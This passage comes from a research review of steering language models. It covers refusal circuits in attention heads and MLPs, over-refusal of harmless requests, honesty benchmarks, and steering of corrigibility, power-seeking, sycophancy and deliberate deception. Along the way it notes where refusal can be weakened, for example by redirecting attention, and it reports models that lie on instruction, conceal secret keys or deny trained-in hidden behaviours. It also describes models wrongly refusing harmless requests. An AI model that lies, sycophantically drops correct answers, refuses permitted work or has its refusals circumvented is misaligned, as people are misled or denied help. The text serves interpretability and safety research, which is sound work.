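The test may also understate the role of attention. The steered models refused nearly everything, so the vector may have been stronger than necessary. Suppose a model refuses when its evidence for refusal exceeds 1, and the vector adds 1.5 through content and 0.6 through attention. Freezing attention leaves 1.5, so the model still refuses. At half strength, the two contributions total 1.05, but content alone adds only 0.75, so freezing attention would prevent the refusal. Repeating the experiment with weaker vectors would reveal such a hidden contribution.

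The recorded weights are also fully free of the vector's influence only for the first word. Once the answer begins "I cannot", even an unsteered model has the start of a refusal in its context, which affects its attention. This is a limited problem, because the first few words usually determine whether the answer is a refusal.

### What the heads pass on

Cheng and colleagues also traced the effect through the connections that run from the output of one head or MLP to the input of a later one. They estimated how much each connection shifted the scores from the unsteered model's next word toward the steered model's. About 10 percent of the connections in Gemma, 11 percent in Llama and 8 percent in Qwen were enough to recover 85 percent of the effect. The remaining connections recovered almost none of it, and random sets twice the size of the selected ones recovered less than 10 percent.

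Many of the important connections lead into values. To see what a head does with the vector there, the researchers worked out its direct contribution to the head's output, which they call the steering value vector:

w = (s ⊙ g) W.

Here s is the steering vector, g is the learned scale that normalization applies to each entry, ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and W combines the head's value and output matrices. The text changes how much of w the head writes but not the direction of w, so one can compute w for every head before running the model on any prompt.

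The researchers then compared each w with the vectors that the model's output matrix assigns to words. In Gemma 2 2B, the closest matches for several heads included "prohibition", "forbidding", "never" and "safety". One head gave words meaning "forbidden" for all three steering vectors tested, each built by a different method. Some of the original steering vectors didn't match readable words. One trained vector for Gemma matched fragments such as "httphttps", but after the heads transformed it, it matched recognizable words about refusal.

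These lists make the mechanism look tidier than it is, because the researchers chose which words to display from each head's top 20. One influential head gave readable words only after they reversed the sign of w, which means it was removing those concepts while other heads added them. Removing the direct contributions provides better evidence, but the results differ between models. The direct contribution to values mattered most in Llama, whereas Qwen lost only 17 points without it and 60 without the direct contribution to the MLPs. Cheng and colleagues did not examine what the MLPs compute.

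### Why query vectors can still work

Torop et al. and Luo et al. changed behaviours such as truthfulness by adding vectors to queries, which act only through attention weights. Changing attention weights can therefore be enough to change a behaviour. This is consistent with the freezing experiment, which shows that a refusal vector added to the residual stream can work without changing attention weights, because it can also act through values and MLPs.

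Cheng and colleagues' result does not predict whether a query vector could induce refusal, and no one seems to have published a test of query steering on refusal in their three models.

Steering other behaviours may also not require changing attention. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* trained vectors to improve reasoning. In both Llama 3.1 8B and the paper's Qwen model, a vector added near the end of the network worked equally well before or after the attention step. But the experiments could not rule out that several attention heads contribute together.

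*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) takes a refusal direction from a transformer and maps it into Mamba, an architecture with no attention heads. The mapped direction controlled refusal in Mamba, while a random one did not. A network can therefore represent and produce refusal without attention weights, although a transformer may still need them to recognize what it should refuse.

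### How a model recognizes a harmful request

Only attention heads can carry information about the request to the position where the answer begins, so natural refusal must depend on heads that attend to the request. The freezing experiment kept every head's attention weights at the values they would have had without steering, so these heads still attended to the request as usual.

In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) measured recognition and refusal separately. They compared 18 pairs of models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each pair had a base model, trained only to predict text, and a version trained further as an assistant. To measure recognition, they trained probes to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones using only what a layer's attention or its MLP added to the residual stream. Averaged over layers, the attention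 probes did better in all 36 models, with the largest lead in the early layers.

For refusal, they converted the residual stream into word scores before and after each component. At each point they computed

log Σ exp(scores of refusal words) − log Σ exp(scores of compliance words).

The change in this number measures how much the component contributed to refusal. A component that doubles the odds of a refusal word relative to a compliance word scores ln 2, or about 0.69. The researchers then subtracted the average score for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones, to remove any push toward refusal that applied to every prompt. By this measure, MLPs contributed more to refusal than attention did in all 18 assistant models, mostly in late layers.

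Reading an intermediate state as if it were the final one probably exaggerates the role of late layers, where the model prepares its next word. But Weng and colleagues also changed attention in earlier layers, which shifted the refusal score. Resetting the later MLPs to their original outputs removed much more of that shift than resetting later attention did. The attention heads seem to supply information about harm that the MLPs turn into a refusal.

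Recognition and refusal also differ in timing. In six Qwen models that reason before they answer, probes could detect harmfulness throughout the reasoning, but the MLPs contributed little to refusal until just before the answer, when their total contribution jumped to a median of 16.8.

Two other studies support parts of this account. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues, 2026) broke down the refusal direction in four models of 2 to 24 billion parameters. Attention supplied most of the signal that distinguished harmful from harmless requests, while the MLPs' contributions were more spread out and sometimes worked against refusal. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that a multilingual model detected harm mainly in its middle layers and wrote refusals in its late ones, along nearly perpendicular directions. That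 could explain how a model can recognize harm about equally well in several languages but refuse more reliably in some.

### How many heads support refusal

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, found that refusal in four chat models depended heavily on a small share of their attention heads, mostly in the middle and upper layers. They then randomly switched heads off during training so that refusal would not depend on any particular few. The trained models spread refusal over more heads and better resisted attempts to get around it, with little loss of general ability.

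*When Thinking Backfires* (2025) instead found its most influential refusal heads in the lower layers. The difference may come from how the researchers looked for them. Huang and colleagues ranked heads by how much they wrote along the refusal direction. *When Thinking Backfires* switched off the models' reasoning and picked heads that attended strongly to the empty space where the reasoning would have gone. Heads that gather information for a refusal may well come earlier than heads that write it.

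A few attention heads can also work against refusal. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) linked a small fraction of heads to a sudden drop in reasoning models' tendency to refuse, and suggested that these heads attended to particular earlier content.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found the refusal signal more widely spread. The top ten heads accounted for only 45 percent of the heads' specific contribution, and it took 67 heads to reach 80 percent. MLPs supplied 38 percent of what the model wrote along the refusal direction at the point of decision. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) transplanted weights between models in two families and found a larger role for MLPs. Refusal transferred mainly with the MLPs, especially those in layers 8 to 11.

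These findings conflict less than their titles suggest, since a component can be sufficient for an effect without being necessary. Siu and colleagues found that steering 28 to 48 percent of the components before a chosen layer reproduced 88 to 101 percent of the effect of steering the residual stream there. Steering only the remaining components did almost nothing in Gemma 2 2B and Phi-4 Mini but still had a noticeable effect in Qwen3 4B and Mistral Small 3.2, so those last two models have some redundancy. The effect of switching off a head can therefore understate its normal role. Srivastava and Panda (2026) found in *Attention Is Where You Attack* that redirecting attention could weaken refusal in two of three models, although removing the most safety-focused heads hardly affected refusal.

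### What post-training changes

Post-training is further training that turns a base model into an assistant. Weng and colleagues found that base models already distinguished harmful from harmless prompts, and post-training did not consistently improve this. Instead, it increased the MLPs' contribution to refusal in all 18 pairs of base and post-trained models, and attention's contribution in 12. The median share of the MLPs' positive contribution that came from the last quarter of the network rose from 23 percent to 64 percent.

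The training method also matters. Nguyen and colleagues compared three methods on base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B. Plain fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate example answers. Reasoning-based fine-tuning adds a written explanation of why each request is safe or harmful. Preference training shows the model a good and a bad answer to the same request. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of harmful requests the model answered harmfully, then the percentage of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests it refused.

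| Model | Base | Plain fine-tuning | With reasoning | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.5 / 6.0 | 34.3 / 59.6 | 6.7 / 42.8 | 1.2 / 34.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72.1 / 0.4 | 31.0 / 36.0 | 7.9 / 0.8 | 0.0 / 31.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 33.3 / 17.2 | 7.4 / 62.4 | 4.3 / 24.0 | 3.8 / 32.0 |

Plain fine-tuning did worst on both measures in every model. Gemma trained with reasoning stands out because it gave far fewer harmful answers than the base model but refused hardly any more harmless requests. If it had simply become more likely to refuse, it would have refused more harmless requests too.

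Nguyen and colleagues swapped internal states between runs on harmful and harmless prompts to see which components caused refusal. In Llama, a single attention head had the largest effect after plain fine-tuning, and it worked against refusal. After training with reasoning, an MLP in the last layer had the largest effect, while preference training spread the effect over many MLPs. In Qwen, MLPs had the largest effects after all three kinds of training. In Gemma, nearly all the tested components had similar effects after plain fine-tuning and after preference training, but training with reasoning made the effects uneven, with the largest in MLPs.

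How developers trained a model partly determines whether its refusals depend more on attention heads or MLPs. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since preference training used a smaller and partly different set of examples. In one repeat of a run on the same Gemma model, 7 percent of harmless prompts switched from refusal to compliance, so small differences between components deserve little weight.

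Steering toward refusal worked better at the layers where the refusal direction was strongest than at those where swapping states had the largest effect. It reduced harmful answers by 18.8 percentage points versus 5.8 in Gemma trained with reasoning, and by 28.2 versus 10.8 in Qwen with plain fine-tuning. This may be because the more effective layers mostly came earlier, which gave later MLPs more chance to turn the added signal into a refusal.

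The side effects of steering toward refusal also differed greatly between models. Accuracy on a general-knowledge test stayed between 53 and 55 percent in Gemma with plain fine-tuning, but fell from 35.5 percent to zero in Llama trained the same way.

### Why models refuse harmless requests

Wang and colleagues examined attention as a possible cause of over-refusal. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B, they measured how much attention the last token of a request gave to its nouns, its verbs and everything else. In harmless requests that sounded harmful, the nouns received less attention than in harmful requests or ordinary harmless ones. The noun often makes the request innocent, as "process" does in the question about Python.

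Wang and colleagues found that steering attention toward the nouns did little to reduce over-refusal. They traced the problem to a small set of heads, mostly in the middle layers, that already gave the harmless noun unusually high attention and then linked it to refusal. If that is right, these heads attend to the right word but their output wrongly promotes refusal, so more attention to the noun could even make over-refusal worse.

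Their remedy was to weaken the output of these heads when the model seemed about to refuse, and then use a second run with a safety instruction to guide the answer. In Qwen2.5 7B, compliance with harmless requests on one benchmark rose from 34 to 87 percent, while the rate of safe responses to harmful requests fell only from 95 to 92 percent.

The evidence for the heads themselves is weaker than these results suggest. In Llama 3 8B, weakening the heads without the second run raised compliance from 79 to 93 percent on one set of harmless requests, but lowered it from 85 to 70 percent on another. The complete method reached 96 percent on that second set, so much of the improvement came from the second run. When the model stopped refusing the Python question, attention to "kill" and "process" mostly rose in the three middle layers the researchers showed, even though they had changed only the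 heads' outputs. Low attention to those words may therefore be partly a result of the false alarm rather than its cause.

Weng and colleagues found signs that models both mistake harmless requests for harmful ones and write refusals too readily. In three models, the harmless requests that the model refused scored higher on both harm recognition and refusal writing than those it answered. The refused requests still scored lower on harm recognition than clearly harmful requests, so a moderate signal of harm can be enough for an unwarranted refusal.

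The two scores determined whether a request got a reminder and whether the reminder stressed safety, helpfulness or both. The tests covered eight models and used requests that the models had previously handled badly. Without reminders, the models refused 88.7 percent of the harmless requests in this set and complied with 96.0 percent of the harmful ones. Reminders chosen from the scores reduced these figures to 55.7 and 35.2 percent. Always adding the safety reminder reduced compliance with harmful requests slightly further, to 30.5 percent, but the models still refused 85.2 percent of the harmless ones.

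### Abstention for other reasons

Models also decline questions that are unclear or that they cannot answer. Researchers call this abstention. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) compared three reasons for it: an ambiguous question, missing knowledge and a conflict with human values. For each reason, they built a vector from 64 pairs of questions that differed only in whatever should make the model abstain. For example, "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" is ambiguous because more than one film has that title, but adding the year 2006 makes it clear.

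The tests of the vectors mainly used Qwen3 4B. Adding a vector in the middle layers made the model abstain more often, whether or not it should have, as one would expect from a fixed vector that lowers the threshold for abstaining. Each vector also affected the other two kinds of abstention, which suggests that all three share a component. A vector meant to make a model refuse harmful requests could therefore also make it decline safe questions.

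Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, studied this overlap in Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, along with versions they trained to refuse for both reasons. They wrote 213 sets of four closely matched questions: one the model could not answer, one it should not answer, and an acceptable version of each. In the layers where the directions for the two kinds of refusal agreed most, their cosine similarities were 0.70 to 0.79, or angles of 37 to 46 degrees.

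The overlap between the two kinds of refusal was uneven. A probe trained on safety refusals also distinguished unanswerable questions from answerable ones with 80 to 86 percent accuracy, but a probe trained on missing knowledge was only 58 to 63 percent accurate on safety, where guessing would give 50. Son and colleagues infer that the safety direction contains more of the shared refusal signal. The knowledge probe may instead have learned a shortcut, since many of the unanswerable questions were about invented people or things. The two kinds of refusal became more distinct in the upper layers, where one aligned with uncertainty and the other with safety and policy.

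The choice of examples also affects how well a vector works. Itai and colleagues got stronger vectors from matched pairs than from harmful and harmless questions taken from separate datasets. Questions from separate datasets can differ in topic and phrasing as well as in whether the model should answer. Cheng and colleagues built their refusal vector from separate datasets, so some of what the heads passed on in the freezing experiment may have been unrelated to refusal.

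## Honesty and truthfulness

A refusal is visible in the text of an answer, but a dishonest answer can look exactly like an honest one. An answer is truthful if it matches the facts, and honest if it matches what the model represents as true. Suppose a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia whenever someone asks neutrally. If it writes "Sydney" in a travel guide, the guide is honest but untruthful. If it writes "Canberra" only because the user wants that answer, the guide is truthful but dishonest.

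The difference between a lie and an honest mistake matters for steering because a model already has the information it needs to correct a lie, but may not have what it needs to correct a mistake.

### What the benchmarks measure

Lin, Hilton and Evans introduced TruthfulQA in 2021 to measure how well models avoid false answers learned by imitating human text. The best model they tested was truthful on 58 percent of questions, compared with 94 percent for people, and the largest models generally did worst. That trend has since reversed. Evans, Chua and Lin explain in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* (2025) that the score depends on both background knowledge and a "truthful orientation". A higher score can therefore reflect more knowledge or better use of it.

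*The MASK Benchmark* measures honesty. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) give a model a reason to state something false, for example in a press statement. They then ask it about the same fact three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. They treat a consistent answer as the model's belief, and count the earlier statement as a lie if it contradicts that belief. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60).

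TruthfulQA and MASK can both reward a model for avoiding the question. "I have no comment" counts as truthful on TruthfulQA, so researchers also grade whether answers are informative. MASK's main score is the share of cases without a lie, so a steering vector that only made a model evasive would still raise it.

### Steering queries and values separately

DISCO, which Torop and colleagues published in September 2025, comes closest to a direct comparison of the two kinds of steering. It uses the same questions to build difference-of-means vectors for queries and for values. Adding a query vector changes only where an attention head attends, while adding a value vector changes only what the head outputs. The table shows results on 243 TruthfulQA questions, in percent. The last column shows the results of adding a vector to the attention input, which steers queries and values at one shared strength.

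| Model and score | Unsteered | Queries | Values | Both | Attention input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | 72.0 | 84.4 | 79.0 | 84.4 | 82.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, open answers true and informative | 46.1 | 65.8 | 83.1 | 80.7 | 82.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, multiple choice | 83.5 | 86.8 | 86.0 | 87.7 | 86.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, open answers true and informative | 67.5 | 75.7 | 82.7 | 86.4 | 90.5 |

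Query steering did slightly to moderately better on multiple choice, and value steering did much better on open answers. Steering both was best or joint best on multiple choice in both models. On open answers, it came second to steering the attention input in Gemma and did worse than value steering in Llama.

The open-answer score combines how often answers are informative with how often they are true. The prompt included an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, and unsteered Llama gave an informative answer only 65.0 percent of the time. Query steering raised that to 92.6 percent but lowered the share of true answers from 80.7 to 71.6 percent. Value steering raised both, to 96.7 and 85.2 percent.

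Dividing the combined score by the informative share gives the proportion of informative answers that were true. In Llama, this was 71 percent without steering, 71 percent with query steering and 86 percent with value steering. In Gemma, the figures were 83, 80 and 86 percent. By this measure, query steering made the models answer more often but not more reliably. The measure may slightly understate the benefit of query steering, since the questions a model had previously declined were probably harder than average.

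### Two answers in the prompt

Torop and colleagues suggest that query steering does well on multiple choice because the prompt contains both the correct answer and an incorrect one, and the query vector can shift attention from one to the other. The prompt for an open question doesn't contain these answers, so the model has to produce the answer itself.

In Llama, query steering raised multiple-choice scores by 12.4 points and value steering by 7.0. On open answers, query steering raised the combined score by 19.7 and value steering by 37.0. The order was the same in Gemma, although the methods differed by only two questions on multiple choice. The competition test predicts this pattern, since reweighting needs sources that carry different information.

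A test of competition would add or remove the competing answers and keep everything else fixed. DISCO changed several other things between the two formats. The multiple-choice vectors came from questions followed by the letter A or B, while the open-answer vectors came from questions followed by whole sentences. The researchers also tuned the strength and the number of heads separately for each format. For multiple choice in Llama, they steered queries at strength 6.6 in 768 heads and values at strength 1.1 in 192 of the 256 sets of shared values. For open answers, they steered queries at strength 3.5 in 280 heads and values at strength 0.49 in 176 sets. Multiple choice also required no written text, so a vector strong enough to ruin a paragraph carried no penalty in that format.

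A cleaner experiment would ask for written answers both with and without the two candidate answers in the prompt, using the same vectors at the same strengths. If the hypothesis is right, query steering should lose most of its benefit when the candidates are removed.

Value steering's 7-point gain in Llama also needs an explanation. The researchers assigned the correct answer to A or B at random, so adding constant evidence for one letter should not help a model with no bias toward either. The unsteered model may have been biased toward one letter, in which case constant evidence for the other would improve accuracy. Alternatively, the vector may have changed how later layers evaluated the two answers. Reporting accuracy separately for questions with A and B as the correct answer would help distinguish these explanations.

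### A shortcut in TruthfulQA

The original multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA paired one correct answer with several incorrect ones, many of them paraphrases of each other. A model could often find the correct answer by picking the odd one out. Evans and colleagues therefore released a version in January 2025 with one correct and one incorrect answer per question, matched in format and length where possible. Nearly all the models they tested did better on the new version, which suggests the models had not relied much on the shortcut.

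DISCO used the new version, which also has a shortcut. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model, Qwen3 4B, to pick the correct answer without seeing the question. It was right 83 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The correct answers evidently share some style or wording that a classifier can learn.

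Chandak and colleagues point out that a model that sees the question need not use such a shortcut. But there is more reason to suspect one with steering than with ordinary prompting, because the vectors come from labelled examples in the same benchmark. A query vector that drew attention to cautiously worded options could raise the multiple-choice score without any connection to truth. It would not help with open questions, which have no options to choose between, so the shortcut would produce the same pattern of results as the researchers' hypothesis. One vector per head can learn far less than a fully trained classifier, so the shortcut may have played no part. Testing whether the steered model still picks the correct answers when the questions are removed would show whether it did.

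### Corrigibility, power and wealth

The same paper also steered corrigibility, power-seeking and wealth-seeking in both directions. Corrigibility here means willingness to accept a change to one's own goals or behaviour, such as always answering in exactly 50 words. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, graded the written answers from 1 to 4. Each steered cell gives the score when the vector promoted the behaviour, then the score when the vector suppressed it.

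| Model and behaviour | Unsteered | Queries | Values | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, corrigibility | 1.94 | 3.29 / 1.66 | 2.93 / 1.28 | 3.49 / 1.33 |
| Llama, power | 1.83 | 2.54 / 1.22 | 2.98 / 1.31 | 3.11 / 1.25 |
| Llama, wealth | 1.71 | 2.05 / 1.58 | 2.43 / 1.24 | 2.47 / 1.17 |
| Gemma, corrigibility | 1.56 | 2.66 / 1.34 | 3.17 / 1.18 | 3.61 / 1.13 |
| Gemma, power | 1.62 | 1.73 / 1.49 | 2.57 / 1.34 | 2.70 / 1.24 |
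| Gemma, wealth | 1.56 | 1.66 / 1.35 | 2.25 / 1.17 | 2.13 / 1.08 |

Value steering beat query steering in 10 of the 12 comparisons, and combining the two beat either alone in 9. Query steering still moved every score in the intended direction, though in Gemma it barely increased power-seeking or wealth-seeking. It worked best for promoting corrigibility, where the prompt describes the proposed change in detail. Torop and colleagues take the query results as evidence that the prompt contains information relevant to these behaviours. This is plausible, but they did not identify which words gained attention.

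They also measured how strong each vector could be before more than 3 percent of answers became ungrammatical or incoherent, except on TruthfulQA, where they used the best-scoring strength. Queries could be steered 3 to 8 times more strongly than values or attention inputs in all 16 combinations of model, task and direction. An attention input vector steers queries and values equally, so the values limit how strongly it can steer the queries. The combined method removes that limit by setting the two strengths separately. To promote corrigibility in Llama, it steered queries at 1.49 and values at 0.171, while attention-input steering used 0.214 for both. The combined method beat attention-input steering in all 12 comparisons in this experiment.

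The higher tolerance is consistent with the algebra, because a head with steered queries still outputs an average of its existing values. But the strengths are multiples of each vector's own difference of means, so a strength of 1 does not have the same effect on queries as on values. A model can also still write fluently after steering has damaged its other abilities. Luo and colleagues found that strong query steering greatly reduced performance in maths and reasoning.

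### When the truth is in a document

Many deployed systems give the model a document to answer from, but the model sometimes answers from memory instead. Attention steering should be most likely to help when the document is correct and the model's memory is out of date, because the truth is already in the context.

*Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (2025) gives strong evidence for this. The researchers identified "contextual heads", which control how much the model uses the relevant passage. When they raised the passage's share of attention in the top 20 of these heads, exact-match accuracy reached 91.6 percent. When they lowered it, accuracy fell as far as 32.0 percent, close to the paper's negative baseline of 27.6 percent. Increasing attention in other heads had little effect. However, the researchers specified which passage was relevant,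 whereas a deployed system would have to identify it.

*On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) reports that increasing attention to the answer's tokens in the document could also make a model answer from the document instead of from memory. But one head already attended strongly to those tokens when the model answered from memory. The model did not use the answer that head had located, so the extra attention may have compensated for a failure elsewhere.

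The researchers used this head without steering anything. They identified which part of the document it attended to and pointed the model to that part in the prompt. In the Vicuna and Llama 3 8B model families, this produced answers more faithful to the document than those from ordinary prompting or from context-aware decoding, an earlier method for favouring the document.

Other researchers train the model to attend differently. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) uses a probe to find statements in the supplied text that conflict with the model's memory, then adds a training penalty that encourages later tokens to attend to those statements. A weighting term keeps the model from focusing too heavily on the conflict. Training permanently changes the model's weights, so the method's success is only indirect evidence for attention steering.

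Content steering can also settle such conflicts. *That's Deprecated!* (2025) studied code generation, where a prompt may describe a newer version of a programming library than the one the model learned. The researchers built a residual stream vector from the difference between conflicting and ordinary prompts. Adding or subtracting it pushed the model toward the prompt or toward its memory. How well this worked depended on the task and on which source they steered toward. They suspect that knowledge that appeared often in training is easier to steer toward.

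Faithfulness to a document differs from both truthfulness and honesty. If the document is wrong, a method that makes the model follow it will make the answers less truthful. If the document's claim conflicts with the model's own memory, reporting it accurately is honest only if the model attributes the claim to the document.

### When the truth is only in memory

Attention steering has less text to emphasize when the prompt contains only the question. In the 15-task experiment, boosting an instruction to answer correctly did not improve trivia answers, and in DISCO, query steering left the reliability of informative answers roughly unchanged.

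Attention still plays some part in recall. When a prompt names a person, early layers may write facts about that person into the residual stream at the name's position, where later heads must read them. More attention to the name could help if the right fact is there but later heads fail to retrieve it, though not if the model never learned the fact or wrote the wrong one.

A model may also have learned two conflicting facts during training. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) created such conflicts with synthetic biographies and then intervened on selected attention heads to change which fact the model gave. The best method succeeded 84 percent of the time in Qwen3 4B and 99 percent in OPT 2.7B, an older model from Meta. On real-world facts, targeting individual heads also worked better than changing whole layers, but the heads responsible for a particular answer were harder to isolate. The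 researchers attribute this difficulty to the training data, in which the number of times each version appears is uncontrolled.

Such an intervention selects between facts the model has stored, and someone has to specify which one is right. A general truthfulness vector has to work without that information. It can make a model less likely to repeat a common misconception when the model has also stored the correct answer, which is the situation TruthfulQA was designed to create. It can't supply a different missing fact for each question, and the fixed vectors Liu tried on medical questions did not improve accuracy.

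### Steering against deliberate deception

Content steering should work better against deliberate deception than against ignorance, because a deceptive model has the correct information and a single change in behaviour could apply to every case. Most of the published experiments steer content.

*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (Góral, Winkels and Basart, 2025) tests an honesty vector spread over many layers, with most of its strength near the middle, on seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. On the MASK benchmark, honesty rose from 20.8 to 38.0 percent in Llama 3.1 8B and from 27.0 to 33.9 percent in Qwen2.5 7B. Steering only the best single layer lowered Qwen's score to 24.4 percent. In Mistral 7B, however, it raised the score from 18.9 to 40.7 percent, while the spread-out vector raised it to 32.9 percent. The reported averages include the quarter of MASK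 used to choose the settings, so the gains may be somewhat too high.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* reports larger gains in larger models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) built an honesty direction from 50 scenarios in which the model had made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and a user asked about it. Their two main methods leave a state alone if it already looks honest. Let r̂ be the honesty direction at length one, and let ρ = r̂ · x be how far the state x lies along it. If ρ is below a threshold m, one method moves the state to a fixed target t:

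x′ = x + (t − ρ) r̂.

The other reflects it across the threshold, at a strength α:

x′ = x + 2α (m − ρ) r̂.

Suppose m = 0, t = 3 and α = 1. The target method moves states at −2 and −0.1 to 3, while the mirror method moves them to 2 and 0.1 respectively. Both methods leave a state at 1 unchanged. Unlike a fixed vector, these methods add an amount that depends on the state, so the prediction that content steering only shifts a criterion does not apply to them.

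In Llama, the target method raised the MASK score from 53.6 to 81.2 percent, and the mirror method raised it to 75.5 percent. The same direction also worked on a copy of the model that training on risky financial data had made less honest. The target method raised that copy's score from 46.2 to 79.4 percent, and the mirror method raised it to 74.6 percent. The direction also helped an automated investigator find about 80 to 90 percent of the hidden behaviours that developers had trained models to deny, compared with about 40 percent using an earlier honesty-steering tool.

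The researchers also steered the impostors in Among Us, a game in which impostors win by deceiving the other players. The other players' win rate rose from 49 percent to 95 percent with the target method and to 80 percent with the mirror method. However, steering could also have made impostors lose by making them play worse. The target method reduced Llama's general abilities because it also pushed many neutral states that fell below the honesty threshold. The mirror method preserved those abilities best, so its 80 percent is the better evidence of a change in honesty.

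Other experiments steer content at different sites. *The Point of No Return* (2026) finds the sentence in a model's reasoning where it commits to deceiving someone, and adds an honest-minus-deceptive vector to the outputs of selected heads. *When Thinking LLMs Lie* (2025) builds its vectors for reasoning models from the residual stream. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) scales single features up or down and finds 112 that can flip a model between revealing a secret key and concealing it. It labels a feature as deception-related because it flipped an answer, which doesn't establish that the feature normally represents deception.

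### Blocking attention to the instruction to lie

In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) intervened on both attention and content in Llama 3.1 8B. They told the model to lie about simple facts, such as the capital of Australia. The formatting tokens between the question and the answer attended to the subject of the question around layer 10 and to words such as "lie" around layers 11 and 12. Blocking either of these attention paths made the model worse at lying.

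They then set the outputs of selected heads to zero, testing on questions that the model normally answered correctly and almost always lied about when told to. Zeroing 12 of the model's 1,024 heads reduced lying to about the rate of ordinary mistakes. Finally, they added an honesty vector at layers 10 to 15, which raised the share of honest answers from 20 to 60 percent despite the instruction to lie. Accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell only from 61.3 to 59.7 percent.

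These results don't show which kind of steering works better, because Huan and colleagues scored the blocked-attention runs on a ten-point scale for the quality of the lie and the vector by the rate of honest answers. They blocked attention to find out how lying works, and did not tune the blocking as a method of control. Blocking attention to the word "lie" also comes close to deleting the instruction from the prompt. Blocking would be less useful against a model that deceives to reach some other goal, where no single word is an instruction to deceive. The researchers tested such a case, a sales agent that talks to a buyer over three rounds, using only vectors. Moderate steering toward honesty gave a better trade-off between honesty and sales than changing the agent's prompt.

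No published experiment seems to compare attention steering with content steering as ways to reduce deliberate deception. The MASK benchmark would suit such a comparison because each prompt contains text that pushes the model to lie. Attention steering could increase the model's attention to an added instruction to be honest or reduce its attention to the text that pushes it to lie, while content steering could use an honesty vector, which needs no instruction. The experiment would also need to test the instruction alone. When Ren and colleagues added one to the system prompt, honesty rose by 12.2 points in Llama 2 7B and 8.8 in Llama 2 13B. Training the models' internal states toward honesty raised it by 6.6 and 13.1 points, so neither approach was clearly better.

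## Sycophancy

Factual sycophancy occurs when a model endorses a false claim because the user appears to believe it, though the model would otherwise reject it. For example, a user asks whether Tyrannosaurus rex lived closer in time to Stegosaurus or to humans, and the model correctly answers humans. When the user replies, "I don't think that's right, are you sure?", the model apologizes and switches to Stegosaurus.

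A model can flatter without giving a false answer to a factual question, for example by praising a weak poem or taking the user's side in a quarrel. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) found no consistent sign that flattery and factual sycophancy share a mechanism. Disabling a small set of weights that supported factual sycophancy in two open models did not reliably reduce praise for users' work or agreement with their personal judgments.

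Changing an answer can also be the right response, for instance when the user supplies a passage from a textbook. Shapira and colleagues judge a change by the support available when the model answers, not by whether the new answer is true. A model can follow good evidence to a false answer or guess a true one without support. A method that stopped a model from ever changing its answers would score well on a sycophancy test but leave the model unable to accept corrections.

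### Where a user's opinion takes effect

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) put a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B" before exam questions. The sentence always named a wrong answer. Seven open models of around 7 billion parameters chose the user's answer 63.7 percent of the time on average, with a range from 46.6 to 95.1 percent. The average probably overstates how often the opinion changed a correct answer, because the set included older models, such as OPT 6.7B, that could answer few of these questions without it.

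The researchers then applied the model's output matrix to its internal state at each layer and compared the scores of the four options. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, no option stood out in the first ten. When the prompt contained no user opinion, the model came to prefer the correct answer in the later layers. When it did contain one, that preference stayed weak, and the user's answer overtook the correct one at about layer 19. So the opinion seems to prevent the correct answer from emerging, rather than overturn a choice the model had already made.

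They also took Llama's internal state from a run without the opinion and put it into a run with the opinion, which cut sycophantic answers by 36 percent. But they made the swap at the last layer, where the state already amounts to an answer, so the result can't show where the opinion first takes effect.

In principle, either kind of steering could interrupt the opinion's influence. Attention steering could make the attention heads that carry it attend less to the user's sentence, and content steering could counteract those heads' output.

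### Steering the heads that respond to doubt

In *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024), Chen and colleagues looked for the individual components of a model that drive sycophantic answers and retrained only those, a method they called pinpoint tuning. In January 2026, Genadi and colleagues reported a way to steer such components without retraining.

The researchers had Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B answer TruthfulQA questions, then expressed polite doubt about the answers. For each attention head, they trained a probe on the head's output to detect when the model was giving up a correct answer. They then took the heads with the most accurate probes and pushed each head's output away from the direction its probe associated with giving up a correct answer. The table shows the percentage of correct first answers that the model replaced with wrong ones.

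| Intervention | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 51.7 |
| System prompt asking for truthfulness | 40.7 | 37.5 |
| Selected heads, probe direction | 34.4 | 25.0 |
| Selected heads, random direction | 45.1 | 42.7 |
| MLP, probe direction | 43.9 | 44.4 |
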